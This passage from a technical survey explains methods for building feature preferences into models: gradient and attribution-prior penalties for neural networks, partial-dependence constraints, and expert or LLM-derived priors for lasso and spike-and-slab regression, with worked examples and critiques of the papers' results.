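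The length of the shortlist sets the steering strength in this method. The preference has no effect if the shortlist has five features, and it alone determines the selection if the shortlist includes every feature. Rossberg and colleagues tested only a shortlist of ten. Repeating the comparison for several lengths, over many random splits, would show how quickly accuracy falls as the preference gets stronger.

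They also suggest building the ratings into the fitting with an adjustable weight, which Wundervald and colleagues' formula could do for trees. In the customer data, contract had the best rating and having a partner had the worst. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their scores are about 0.83 and 0.53. With λ₀ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the formula multiplies the gain by 0.91 for contract and 0.77 for having a partner, so a split on having a partner would need about 19% more gain than a split on contract. A feature outside the top ten could still enter the model if its gain were large enough.

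## Steering neural networks through the training loss

A neural network passes the features through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and usually replaces negative sums with zero. A feature's effect depends on all the weights along every route from it to the output, so there is no single weight per feature to shrink. There are also no splits whose gain an analyst could multiply. Suppose BMI reaches the output through one unit, with a weight of 1 going in and a weight of 1 coming out. Weights of 0.01 and 100 would give the same predictions, so a penalty on the first weight alone could become tiny while the network relied on BMI just as much.

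The usual solution is to compute an importance score from the whole network and add it to the loss. The score has to be differentiable, meaning it changes smoothly with the weights, because training uses gradient descent. Each step calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the total loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. A feature's rank would not work as a score because a small change in the weights usually leaves the rank the same, which gives no direction for adjusting them.

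The score also has to be quick to compute, because the software recomputes it at every step. Ross and colleagues timed LIME, a popular method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to many altered copies of the case. LIME took about a second per explanation on small colour images, while an input gradient took 13 millionths of a second.

### Penalising unwanted gradients

Ross and colleagues therefore built their loss on input gradients. For cases n, features j and classes k, it is

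Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- The first sum is the ordinary cross-entropy, where yₙₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability.
- The middle sum contains the preference. The mask Aₙⱼ is 1 if someone has marked feature j as irrelevant in case n, and 0 otherwise. For each marked input, the loss adds the squared slope of the log probabilities, summed over the classes.
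- The last sum is a ridge penalty on all the network's weights, with λ₂ = 0.0001.

In most of the experiments λ₁ was 1,000, which made the first two sums similar in size.

Ross and colleagues chose log probabilities because they worked best in practice. One advantage is that the penalty still has an effect when the model is confident. In the logistic model from the first section, which has a weight of 0.8 on waist, the slope of the probability is only 0.008 for a patient at 99% risk, so penalizing it would do almost nothing. The slope of the summed log probabilities is 0.8 × (1 − 2p), or −0.78 for the same patient. With two classes, however, this slope is zero at exactly 50% risk, where the probability is most sensitive to waist. The penalty limits reliance in such uncertain cases only indirectly, because the same weights also produce the confident predictions.

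Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of unwanted features rather than enlarge those of wanted ones, because even a relevant feature should often have a small gradient far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. An unwanted feature's gradient has a clear target, zero. A doctor who wants the network to rely on waist rather than BMI would therefore mark BMI as irrelevant for every patient and leave waist unmarked.

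### How many marked examples change the rule

Toy Color, the data set of two-rule images from the first section, shows how much marking this takes. Each image has 5 × 5 pixels, each in one of four colours. In one class, the four corners have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither rule holds.

Ross and colleagues had to mark the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to make the network switch from the corner rule to the top-row rule. With fewer marked images or a weaker penalty, the network often learned a mixture of the two rules. However, 50 marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them. The network trained on batches of 256 images, so if 50 marked images were scattered among about 20,000, more than half of the batches would contain none, and nothing would discourage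 the corner rule during those steps.

When nobody knows which inputs to mark, Ross and colleagues suggest training a network, marking the inputs with the largest gradients, and training again. On Toy Color, the second network found the top-row rule. The third network, trained with both rules penalised, did no better than guessing. The procedure thus gives a rough list of the alternative rules the data allow, much like a few samples from a Rashomon set.

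Either rule sorts the images perfectly, so the corner pixels have no unique signal. Penalising them still lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suspect that the top-row rule is harder to learn, because four corners can match in only 4 ways while three pixels can all differ in 24. The estimates in the second section leave out this loss of accuracy because they compare the best possible models, not the ones that training finds with a small sample.

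Other masks reduced how much data the network needed. When Ross and colleagues marked everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. Marking everything except the three top-row pixels also helped consistently. These masks rule out many useless inputs, whereas a mask on the corners alone rules out the easiest pattern but none of the useless inputs.

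### From gradients to attribution priors

A gradient describes the model's behaviour only close to one case. Suppose a network's prediction rises by 0.4 units per centimetre of waist up to 100 cm and is flat above that. For a patient with a 120 cm waist, the gradient with respect to waist is zero, so any penalty on it is also zero, even though the large waist has raised the prediction.

Integrated gradients avoids this problem by comparing the patient with a reference case. With a reference waist of 80 cm, it averages the slope from 80 to 120 cm, which gives 0.2, and multiplies this by the 40 cm difference. The result is 8 units, exactly the amount by which the prediction rose. But someone has to choose the reference, and an accurate average takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per case. One early attempt to train with integrated gradients took up to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

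In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) replaced the single reference with an average over the training data, a method they call expected gradients. Each training step uses another randomly drawn case as the reference and computes the gradient at one random point on the path between it and the current case. A single draw gives a poor estimate, but the errors average out over thousands of steps, so one extra gradient computation per step was enough. For a linear model, the average equals the SHAP value from the first section, which is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean.

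Erion and colleagues call any penalty on such scores an attribution prior, and count the loss function from Ross and colleagues as the first. Most earlier priors set a target for each feature, while the three that Erion and colleagues introduced describe relations between features. Their results differed a lot between tasks.

In the first task, the neural network used gene activity to predict how leukaemia patients' cells would respond to drugs. The penalty encouraged similar scores for genes that interact in a published biological network. This gave the best predictions of all the methods compared. The benefit disappeared when the gene network was randomly rewired, which is good evidence that the biological knowledge was responsible. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients did not significantly improve on an ordinary neural network.

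A penalty that concentrated importance in a few features also improved predictions of ten-year survival in an experiment that used only 100 patients for training and was repeated 200 times. It outperformed several standard ways of making a network use fewer features.

For photographs, the penalty made neighbouring pixels have similar scores. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, accuracy fell from 93% to 85%, but the network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one on very noisy images. The drop was this large partly because Erion and colleagues chose the penalty strength that made neighbouring scores most similar while keeping accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. With a limit of 1%, they still found a modest gain in robustness.

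Unlike these three penalties, Picchiotti and Gori's ceilings on importance apply to named features. In a small test on 1,000 German loan records, a ceiling of zero on gender reduced its average score to zero, and the applicant's job became more important. They divide each feature's score by that of the most important feature in the same case. A network could therefore meet a ceiling above zero by relying more on another feature, without relying less on the one being limited.

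### Rewarding features as well as penalising them

Blunk and colleagues wanted to encourage well-established features directly. Their loss has a penalty for each feature in a discouraged set D and a reward for each in an encouraged set E:

loss(θ) + λ × (Σ |cᵢ| over D − Σ |cᵢ| over E)

Here cᵢ is the influence of feature i on the network's predictions. They tried two ways of measuring it.

Contextual decomposition splits the network's output into a part due to the chosen feature and a part due to everything else. It does so layer by layer in a single pass through the network. The part due to the feature can be arbitrarily large, so the reward has no upper limit.

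The alternative is the conditional mutual information between the feature and the prediction, given the true outcome. It measures how much the feature reveals about the prediction to someone who already knows the outcome. This also works for properties that are not inputs, such as the asymmetry of a mole in a photograph, as long as someone has recorded them. The quantity, I, can be infinite, so Blunk and colleagues transform it:

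c = √(1 − e^(−2I))

The result lies between 0 and 1. An I of 0.5 gives 0.80 and an I of 2 gives 0.99. For normally distributed variables, c is the size of the correlation between feature and prediction after accounting for the outcome. Estimates of I from a batch of cases can be slightly negative, and the method leaves those untransformed.

Blunk and colleagues used a separate test to check whether the steering had worked. They replaced a feature with random noise of the same mean and variance, measured how much the error changed, and divided this by the change for the unsteered network. An influence of 1 therefore means that the network relies on the feature as much as it did before steering.

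Suppose the outcome equals a single feature with variance 1. An unsteered model with a weight of 1 has an error of 0 with the real feature and 2 when noise replaces it. A model with a weight of 0.5 has errors of 0.25 and 1.25. Noise raises its error by 1, compared with 2 for the unsteered model, so its influence is correctly 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. But the formula takes the absolute value of this ratio, which can hide a serious fault. A model with a weight of −1 uses the feature in the wrong direction, so noise lowers its error from 4 to 2. The formula still gives it an influence of 1, the same as the unsteered model, so the test should keep the sign of the ratio.

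### The redundant regression experiment

The main experiment used synthetic data with deliberately redundant inputs. Blunk and colleagues drew six independent variables, added them up with random weights between 0 and 1 to get the outcome, and mixed the six variables into nine inputs. The outcome had no noise, and six of the nine inputs were enough to reconstruct it exactly. They made nine such data sets, each with 1,400 training cases, and trained a network with one hidden layer to rely either less or more on the first three inputs.

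The table shows the average squared error on test data. A model that always predicted the mean would score about 2, which is the outcome's average variance.

| λ | Discouraged, contextual decomposition | Discouraged, bounded measure | Encouraged, contextual decomposition | Encouraged, bounded measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 45.5 | 0.000 |
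| 1 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 9.4 million | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 52 million | 0.413 |
| 10,000 | 0.657 | 0.911 | 55 million | 1.753 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.980 | 0.957 | 58 million | 1.873 |

Blunk and colleagues conclude that steering generally worked but was very sensitive to λ, and that extreme settings produced useless models. With contextual decomposition, even a reward of 0.01 produced an error more than 20 times the variance of the outcome. At λ = 1 the error was over 9 million, compared with 0.005 for the bounded measure. The bounded measure's error grew far less, but at λ = 10,000 it reached 1.75, which was not much better than predicting the mean for everyone.

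All of these errors must come from the reward or penalty itself and from how training responds to it, because the network doesn't have to lose any information it needs. It could predict perfectly from the last six inputs alone, or from the first three together with three of the others. The formulas in the second section therefore give an accuracy loss of zero whether the network is steered away from the first three inputs or towards them.

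With contextual decomposition, the likely cause is the same unbounded reward that made the linear model's weights grow without limit. Redundant inputs make this worse. If two features are identical, weights of 1,001 and −1,000 give the same predictions as weights of 1 and 0, but make the first feature's influence 1,001 times as large. The network can keep increasing the reward by enlarging weights that cancel each other, and even a small imprecision in the cancellation then causes a very large error.

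The bounded measure has a subtler problem in data without noise. A perfect model's prediction equals the outcome, so once the outcome is known, no feature adds information about the prediction. Every feature therefore has zero influence, even those the model relies on. The network can increase the reward only by making errors that vary with the encouraged features. In theory these errors could be tiny, because the measure depends on how closely they follow the feature, not on their size. This may be why the loss was so small at λ = 1. At λ = 10,000, a gain of just 0.0002 in total influence outweighs a 1.75 increase in error, so training puts almost no weight on accuracy. Real outcomes are noisy, so even the best model would have some influence to reward, and the conflict between accuracy and the reward should be milder.

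When the three inputs were discouraged at the highest λ in the table, the network lost about half of the variance it could have explained. It should have lost none, because removing those inputs adds no loss and the upper limit from the second section is therefore zero. Training evidently did not find the true minimum. An analyst who wants a preference this strong should delete the features and fit an ordinary network.

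For a moderate preference, discouragement is still the better choice. At λ = 1, it added at most 0.002 to the error with either measure. The clinic manager who wants a network to rely on BMI can penalise waist, as he could in the linear model.

### Prescribing the average response

Sometimes a person knows more about how a feature affects the outcome than about how important it should be. An engineer may know that concrete hardens quickly at first and then more and more slowly, but have no view on how its age should rank against the amount of cement. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, 2026) presents a way to build such knowledge into a network.

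Partial dependence is the model's average prediction when a feature has the same value in every case. To compute it for an age of 28 days, the software sets the age of every concrete sample to 28, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the predictions. Repeating this for many ages gives a curve. The training loss then becomes

(1 − λ) × squared prediction error + λ × squared distance between the model's curve and the required curve

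The user supplies the general form of the curve, such as a × ln(age) + b, but doesn't need to know a and b. The algorithm first fits the curve to the raw outcomes. It then trains the network for 50 passes through the data, refits a and b to the network's own curve, and repeats. Claes and colleagues tried λ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and kept the one with the lowest prediction error on validation data.

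They tested the method on three problems with known formulas and two real data sets.

| Data | Constrained response | Training set sizes | Result compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman's formula, ten inputs | Sine of the product of two inputs | 300, 150, 50 | Lower error at every size |
| Product formula, ten correlated inputs | A cubic times a cosine | 300, 150, 50 | 50 cases about as good as 300 without the constraint |
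| Strength of concrete | Logarithm of age | 100, 50, 25 | Lower error in small samples, no gap in larger ones |
| pH of inland waters | Logarithm of alkalinity | 100, 50, 25 | Lower error, especially in small samples |
| Swinging pendulum | Sine of the angle | 50, 25, 10 trajectories | 25 about as good as 50 in the best version |

The benefit depended on how hard the response was to learn from the data. Two other inputs in Friedman's formula have linear effects, and constraining those made very little difference because the ordinary network had already learned them.

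The largest gains came outside the range of the training data. In one experiment, the networks trained only on concrete up to 15 days old and then had to predict the strength of older samples. Ordinary networks did badly, as did networks whose curve was constrained only at the ages in the training data. When Claes and colleagues constrained the curve at evenly spaced ages across the full range, the network predicted almost as well as one trained on all ages. The pattern was the same in the pH data, where the networks trained on water with an alkalinity below 250 and had to make predictions for water above that level, up to about 8,000.

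Relying on the constraint beyond the training data is also risky, because there are no observations there to correct a wrong curve. When Claes and colleagues replaced the logarithm of age with the square root of age, the constraint no longer helped within the observed range. For older concrete, it worked nearly as well as with the logarithm, probably because both curves rise and gradually flatten. They did not test a curve that rises where the true response falls, which could make predictions much worse.

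A constraint on the average also does not limit how a feature affects individual cases. In the exclusive-or example, the correct model's average prediction is 50% whether or not A is present, so its curve for A is flat even though every prediction depends on A. Requiring a flat curve for BMI would therefore not stop a network from using BMI in combination with other features. Claes and colleagues suggest constraining the curves of individual cases instead, but have not yet tried it.

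### Requiring an order of importance

A user who has only a ranking of features could use IGBO, the method in *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization* (Fouladi and Rahmani, 2026). The user draws arrows between features to show which should matter more, and sets a minimum and maximum gap in importance for each pair. IGBO measures importance with integrated gradients. When the step that improves predictions would make the importance scores match the ranking less well, or the reverse, IGBO combines the parts of the two steps that do not conflict.

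The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the arrows. In the text, an arrow from v to u means that u should be more important, but the formula below requires v to have the higher score, and a later section also draws arrows from the more important feature to the less important one. It would help to test an implementation first on two features with an obvious order. Picchiotti and Gori's paper has a similar slip. Taken literally, its final formula gives the largest penalty when the network respects every ceiling.

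IGBO's scores can also be positive or negative. A feature that strongly lowers the outcome can score below one that has no effect, so ranking features by score does not rank them by importance. Positive and negative contributions may cancel when averaged across cases. For example, if the inputs are symmetric around zero and the reference case is all zeros, every feature in a linear model has an average score of zero, whatever its weight.

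IGBO was tested only on a linear model with ten features and invented data. The ranking came from a larger network. IGBO reduced the squared error from 1,004 to 292, while the larger network's error was 1.85. Fouladi and Rahmani credit the ranking for this improvement, but the steered model did not follow the ranking any better than the unsteered one. Ordinary least squares gives the lowest training error any linear model can have, and with 1,000 cases and 11 parameters it should predict new cases almost as well. The unsteered model had probably not finished training, so the experiment is not evidence that requiring a ranking improves accuracy.

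### What the user supplies and what it costs to compute

The methods differ as much in the knowledge they require as in their running time.

| Method | What the user supplies | Extra computation during training |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Marks on irrelevant inputs, for some or all cases | One input gradient per case |
| Erion and colleagues | A differentiable formula for the pattern of scores | One or more gradients per step |
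| Picchiotti and Gori | A ceiling for each chosen feature | A separate importance score for every case |
| Blunk and colleagues, contextual decomposition | Lists of features to encourage and discourage | A decomposition of each pass through the network |
| Blunk and colleagues, bounded measure | The same lists | An estimate of mutual information from each batch |
| Claes and colleagues | The form of a response curve and the range it covers | A prediction for every pair of curve point and training case |
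| Fouladi and Rahmani | An ordering, with a minimum and maximum gap per pair | Many gradients per case, 20 in the experiment |

Each gradient in a penalty also has to be differentiated again with respect to the network's weights, which adds to the running time. In their income experiment, Picchiotti and Gori trained on one case at a time to score each one, which loses most of the speed of modern hardware. In Claes and colleagues' method, a curve with 256 points and 300 training cases takes 76,800 predictions. They can use a random sample of the cases instead, though this makes the curve noisier, and they say the method is meant for small data sets.

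Published speed comparisons should be read with some care. One paper reported that a penalty based on contextual decomposition was much faster than expected gradients. Erion and colleagues, who developed expected gradients, traced the difference to errors in that paper's version of their method and found that expected gradients often trained faster.

The gradient penalty is the simplest starting point for the doctor who distrusts BMI. She marks the same column for every patient, which takes no annotation work, and the extra computation is small. If the network's response to BMI flattens out at high or low values, expected gradients are a better basis for the same penalty. With photographs, someone has to mark the unwanted region in each image, and that work may well cost more than the computing.

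## Testing whether the data support a preference

The penalties, gain multipliers and loss terms of the last three sections build a preference into a model whether or not the preference is correct. The clinic manager prefers BMI for convenience, so data can't show that he is wrong. The doctor who distrusts BMI makes a testable claim, that a model relying more on waist circumference will predict at least as well. Statisticians treat such a claim as prior information, meaning a belief about the weights held before seeing the data.

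### What prior information gains and loses

One weight is enough to show the trade-off. Take a standardised feature that is unrelated to the others, a noise variance of 1 and n patients. The ordinary estimate then misses the true weight b by an average squared error of about 1/n, which is 0.025 for 40 patients. If the doctor believes that BMI has no effect of its own, and her penalty halves the estimate, the average squared error becomes

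¼ × 1/n + ¼ × b²

The 1/n term is variance, which comes from chance differences between one sample of patients and another. The b² term is squared bias, which comes from pulling the estimate towards zero when the true value is not zero. If the doctor is right and b is 0, the error falls from 0.025 to 0.006, but if b is 0.5, it rises to 0.069.

Her belief doesn't have to be exactly right. With 40 patients, halving the estimate lowers the error whenever b is between −0.27 and 0.27. With 4,000 patients, halving helps only if b is between −0.027 and 0.027, because the ordinary estimate is already precise. A belief of fixed strength should count for less as data accumulate. glmnet adds the penalty, multiplied by λ, to the average loss, so an analyst who wants a ridge penalty to act like a fixed prior has to divide λ by ten when the number of cases grows tenfold.

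Alexander and Mortveit (2026), in *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection*, let experts state their beliefs as probabilities. Each expert says how likely each feature is to belong in the model, with 0.5 meaning no view. The method combines these into one probability e per feature and searches for the set of at most k features that minimises

total squared error / (2 × noise variance) − Σ log(e / (1 − e)) over the features used

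If e is 0.2 for BMI and the noise variance is 1, BMI enters the model only if it lowers the total squared error by more than 2.77. That threshold stays the same as patients are added, while the total error that a useful feature removes grows. In the earlier example, banning BMI added 0.018 to the squared error per patient, so about 154 patients are enough to overcome the doctor's doubt.

The method combines experts' opinions by computing the probability that a majority would vote for the feature, so three doctors who each say 0.8 produce 0.896. This assumes their opinions are independent, which is doubtful if they learned from the same textbooks. Experts may rank features instead, but the method then assigns a probability of 1 to a feature that everyone ranks first and 0 to one that everyone ranks last, and treats both as fixed rules. A single doctor's ranking would therefore force her top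 feature into the model and exclude her last one, whatever the data show. Alexander and Mortveit have not yet reported results on any data.

### Learning how far to trust advice

Their method also doesn't allow for the possibility that the experts are poor judges in general. To learn that from data, a method must be able to adjust how strongly it follows the experts' advice, down to ignoring it entirely.

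LLM-Lasso has one. Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Lasso*, get their advice from a large language model, which receives the names of the features and a description of the task but no data. If w is the importance the language model gives a feature, the feature's penalty factor in a weighted lasso is

w^(−η)

At η = 0, every penalty factor is 1 and the method is an ordinary lasso. At η = 1, the penalty on a feature with importance 5 is one-fifth of the penalty on a feature with importance 1, and at η = 5 it is 1/3,125. The value of η comes from cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and measures the loss on the rest.

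Zhang and colleagues claim in their abstract that LLM-Lasso never performs worse than the lasso, but their argument supports this only for cross-validation loss, which cannot be higher than the lasso's because η = 0 is one of the options. Loss on new cases can still be higher. To test the method with poor guidance from the language model, they replaced the names of the 800 most relevant genes in a 1,592-gene task with random strings, so its scores rested largely on invented facts. LLM-Lasso stayed about as accurate as the lasso, while a method that selected genes directly from the scores did worse than random selection.

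The multi-list method of Xu and colleagues, described earlier, instead learns shares that always add up to 1, so they only compare the lists with each other. A single list gets a share of 1 however bad it is, so a separate tuning setting has to limit its influence.

### Advice of known quality

Skinner, Guo and Li's *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* contains the most informative test, because the researchers controlled how good the advice was. They measured its quality as

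agreement = 1 − average of |rescaled weight − truth|

The weights run from 1 to 5 and are rescaled to between 0 and 1. The true value is 1 for an active feature (one that affects the outcome) and 0 for the rest. If only the first of four features is active and the weights are 5, 3, 1 and 1, the rescaled weights are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the agreement is 0.875.

Each simulated data set had 1,000 features, 20 of them active, and either 100 or 250 cases. Every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5. The researchers generated 25 sets of weights, with agreement from 0.5 (random) to 1 (perfect), and averaged the results over 500 repetitions.

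When agreement was 0.7 or less, LLM-Lasso's error in the estimated weights was up to 1.64 times the plain lasso's. Prediction error may have risen less, but it was not reported for the simulations.

Even at an agreement of 0.7, about nine out of ten features with the top weight are irrelevant. The paper's formula for generating weights gives the top weight to about 8 of the 20 active features and about 69 of the 980 irrelevant ones. A feature with that weight is still five times as likely to be active as the average feature. With 100 cases, LLM-Lasso selected 36% of the irrelevant features that had the top weight, compared with 7% for the plain lasso. It never selected an active feature that had the lowest weight, whereas the plain lasso found 90% of the active features.

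The measure can also give a high score to an adviser who knows nothing useful. Someone who gave the lowest weight to every feature except one irrelevant one would score 0.979, because 980 of the 1,000 features are irrelevant.

### Why cross-validation kept poor advice

Cross-validation should have set η to zero when the advice was poor. Skinner and colleagues suspect that moderately good weights cause it to choose the wrong η, and they also attribute the failure to the randomness of cross-validation. Three details of the simulation make both explanations plausible.

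- Ten of the eleven values of η that they tried follow the advice. With 100 cases the loss estimates are noisy, and nothing in the procedure favours zero. If all eleven values were equally likely to have the lowest estimated loss, cross-validation would choose zero only one time in eleven.
- The smallest value above zero was 1, which already makes some penalties five times as large as others. A grid with values such as 0.1 and 0.3 would have allowed a little trust.
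- Wrong features can predict well here. All 1,000 features share a common component, which accounts for about 95% of the variance in the outcome. A model built on irrelevant features can capture most of that, so its cross-validation loss may look acceptable although its weights are wrong.

The LLM Sparsity Prior uses the same weights differently. It builds on spike-and-slab regression, in which each feature is either in the model or out of it, and the method averages over many combinations. The prior probability that a feature is in the model is

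θ = s × w^η / (average of w^η over all features)

where s is the share of features that the analyst expects to matter. The method doesn't choose a single η by cross-validation. It starts with a probability of one half that η is exactly zero, spreads the other half evenly over the values 1 to 10, and updates these probabilities as it fits the model.

The data can change the probabilities of different values of η. For example, suppose half the features have weight 2, the other half have weight 1, and η is either 0 or 1, with a 50% probability of each. If 20 features fit the data best and 18 of them have the higher weight, that result is about 79 times as likely under η = 1 as under η = 0, so the probability of η = 1 rises to 99%. If only 10 of the 20 have the higher weight, the probability of η = 1 falls from 50% to 24%. In practice, the method estimates η and the set of features together,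 since each affects the other.

This worked much better than cross-validation. With random weights, the error in the estimated weights stayed within 0.1 of the error from the same method without advice. With 100 cases and an agreement of 0.9, the advice reduced the error of spike-and-slab regression from 29.78 to about a quarter of that. But 29.78 was a very poor starting point, since a model with every weight set to zero would have had an error of only 20.

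The simulation did not include advice that favours irrelevant features over active ones. The mistakes in the simulated advice were also random, while a person's mistakes tend to be related. For example, a doctor who overrates BMI may also overrate every other measure based on weight.

### Results on kidney injury

Skinner and colleagues then predicted kidney injury after heart surgery, measured by the rise in blood creatinine. They used five groups of 163 to 265 patients, with more than 1,000 features each. GPT-5.2 scored every feature from 1 to 5 without seeing any patient data. The table gives the squared error on held-out patients, multiplied by 100, for ordinary spike-and-slab regression and for the spike-and-slab lasso, a related method with lasso-like penalties. For "stated probabilities", the language model estimated the probability that each feature belonged in the regression model,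 and the method used these estimates without adjustment.

| Patients | Spike-and-slab: no advice | LLM Sparsity Prior | Stated probabilities | Spike-and-slab lasso: no advice | LLM Sparsity Prior | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 4.34 | 4.11 | 4.60 | 3.81 | 3.79 | 3.82 |
| Female smokers | 8.00 | 7.31 | 10.61 | 7.17 | 7.04 | 7.20 |
| Black men | 6.83 | 6.29 | 10.21 | 6.31 | 6.29 | 6.15 |
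| Liver disease | 3.66 | 3.63 | 4.93 | 3.49 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| Immunocompromised | 17.57 | 17.17 | 18.52 | 14.30 | 13.71 | 13.69 |

The advice lowered the error of spike-and-slab regression by 5% on average. For the spike-and-slab lasso, the error fell in four groups, each time by less than the largest standard error, and rose in the fifth. The choice of method mattered more than the advice, since the spike-and-slab lasso without advice beat spike-and-slab regression with it in four of the five groups.

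Taking the stated probabilities at face value raised the error of spike-and-slab regression in every group, by 5% to 49%. Alexander and Mortveit's method may have the same problem because it also accepts stated probabilities as they are, although those probabilities would come from human experts.

With advice, the model also selected blood transfusion during surgery, a known risk factor for kidney injury that it had not selected without advice. The estimated probability that transfusion belonged in the model rose from 2.5% to 60%. The language model had given transfusion a weight of 4 out of 5, so its selection is not independent evidence that it matters. Skinner and colleagues did not try shuffled weights on these patients, so their results don't show how much of any benefit came from the medical knowledge rather than simply from using uneven weights.

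### Validating advice across several kinds of model

Statsformer, a framework from January 2026, applies the same idea to several kinds of model. In *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026) fit a lasso, boosted trees, a random forest and a support vector machine several times each, giving a language model's scores a different amount of influence each time. The scores change the penalties in the lasso, the chance that a feature is available to a tree, and the scale of the features in the support vector machine. Each version predicts the cases left out of its training data. The framework then averages the predictions of all the versions, using the non-negative weights that best predict those cases. If the scores are useless, the versions that ignore them should receive most of the weight.

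Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected loss of this average exceeds that of the best possible weighted average of the same versions by at most a margin proportional to

√(K × log(LK/δ) / n)

for K folds, L versions, n cases and a probability δ that the bound fails. With 5 folds, 20 versions, 200 cases and δ = 0.05, this is 0.44, before multiplying by constants that depend on the loss and the range of the predictions. With 20,000 cases it is 0.04. Bad advice is therefore provably harmless only when there are many cases, which is when advice is least needed. The proof also assumes bounded predictions, new cases from the same population, and models that change little when refitted to all the data.

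The test results are more encouraging than the bound. Compared with the same framework without advice, the scores lowered the error by 26% on a leukaemia data set with 1,000 genes and 189 cases, and by between 0% and 5% on seven other data sets. When the researchers inverted the scores, so that the least relevant features looked most relevant, performance returned to about the level without advice. In simulations with perfect advice, the gain was large when there were more features than cases, and almost disappeared with 500 cases and 30 features.

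The paper also reports how often the advised version did "at least as well" as the unadvised one, and treats rates above 50% as evidence of improvement. Ties count as wins, so two identical methods would score 100%. On one data set, the rate was 64% even though the average error did not improve.

Inverted scores are also easier to detect than the half-right advice that misled LLM-Lasso, and Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the test with half-right advice. Averaging over several models should help, because the framework can give the advice a little weight without choosing one setting. But the result combines different kinds of model, which makes it harder to check which features it relies on.

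### Language models in place of experts

In all these experiments, a language model or a simulation takes the place of a human expert. The formulas work the same way whoever supplies the weights, and there is no reason to think that half-right advice is safer when it comes from a person, though a person's advice may be right more or less often. Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar's *LLM-Select* found that features chosen by a language model that had never seen the data could compete with those chosen by the lasso. This result doesn't show how well a particular doctor would choose, and a doctor could not score 1,000 features with equal care.

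Prior information must also come from somewhere other than the training data. If the doctor formed her view by studying the clinic's own records, a model that uses both her view and those records counts the same evidence twice. Language models raise a similar problem because their training text may include published analyses of the data. Skinner and colleagues used unpublished hospital records to avoid this, but the Statsformer tests included well-known public data sets.

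### What people add when they label features

Research on advice from ordinary people is older. In *End-User Feature Labeling*, Wong, Oberst and colleagues (2011) asked 43 people without a computer science background to help a program sort messages into four topics: computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space. Each participant received 24 sorted messages and had 12 minutes to highlight any words or phrases that seemed typical of a topic. The program classified a new message mainly by comparing it with similar training messages. If the new message contained words highlighted for a topic, the program treated training messages from that topic as more similar to it.

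The highlighted features improved the classification on average but made it worse for some participants. An automatic procedure that picked the most informative words did better, but the comparison was unfair because the procedure searched all 2,925 messages, far more than any participant saw.

People also chose features that were more closely related in meaning to the topics than the automatic procedure's, but only about half as informative on average. For medicine, the automatic procedure ranked "writes" first, and no participant chose it. The word probably came from the lines that introduce quoted messages, and it might not identify medical texts anywhere else. A test on messages from the same source would not show any benefit from avoiding such a word.

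About 40% of the participants' features were new to the program, such as the phrase "space shuttle" or "for sale" together with a dollar sign. Feature weights can't express this kind of knowledge, because they apply only to features that the model already has.

People's time is limited, so the choice of which features to ask them about also matters. In a user study, *Interactive Elicitation of Knowledge on Feature Relevance Improves Predictions* (2016) found that choosing these features with a model of the user's knowledge worked significantly better than choosing them at random.

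### When the preference is what the model predicts

If a model's task is to predict a traveller's own choices, her statement that price matters more to her than the airline is direct evidence about the target. A doctor's view of BMI, by contrast, is a claim about disease and may be wrong.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use such statements to train a reward model, which scores options by how much a person would like them. The usual training data are choices between two options. If the model gives options A and B the scores R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that the person chooses A is

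exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Peng and colleagues add questions about single features, such as which of two mushrooms has the better colour, and give the answers the same weight in the loss as choices between whole mushrooms. They also ask which features mattered for the choice, and assume that the others did not. The software can then swap the values of any of the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and keep the same answer. If a person mentions one of six features, a single choice yields up to 31 extra training examples.

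People sometimes leave a feature out only because it was the same in both options, and they may care about it in other cases. The method allows for this by swapping only the values that occur in the pair. Swapping two equal values changes nothing, so it adds no false information.

In simulations, the combined method learned accurate scores from fewer choices than ordinary training did, especially when only one feature mattered. A study with 36 people gave similar results. The researchers gave the participants scoring rules and trained them to apply the rules, so the study shows that people can communicate a known preference. It does not show that they can correctly explain choices based on their own tastes. Participants who described the important features did not find the task significantly harder than those who only chose between mushrooms, but with 12 people in each group, the study could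 easily have missed a difference.

### A test for a new preference

For a preference that makes a claim about prediction, an analyst can run the following test with any steering method.

1. Write down the preference and the reason for it before looking at the results.
2. Divide the data into folds. For each fold, fit one model with the preference and one without it to the remaining data, and tune both equally thoroughly without using the held-out fold.
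3. Compare the two models' losses case by case on the held-out folds. If the preference lowers the log loss by 0.005 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 between patients, it takes about 1,600 patients for the average to reach twice its standard error.
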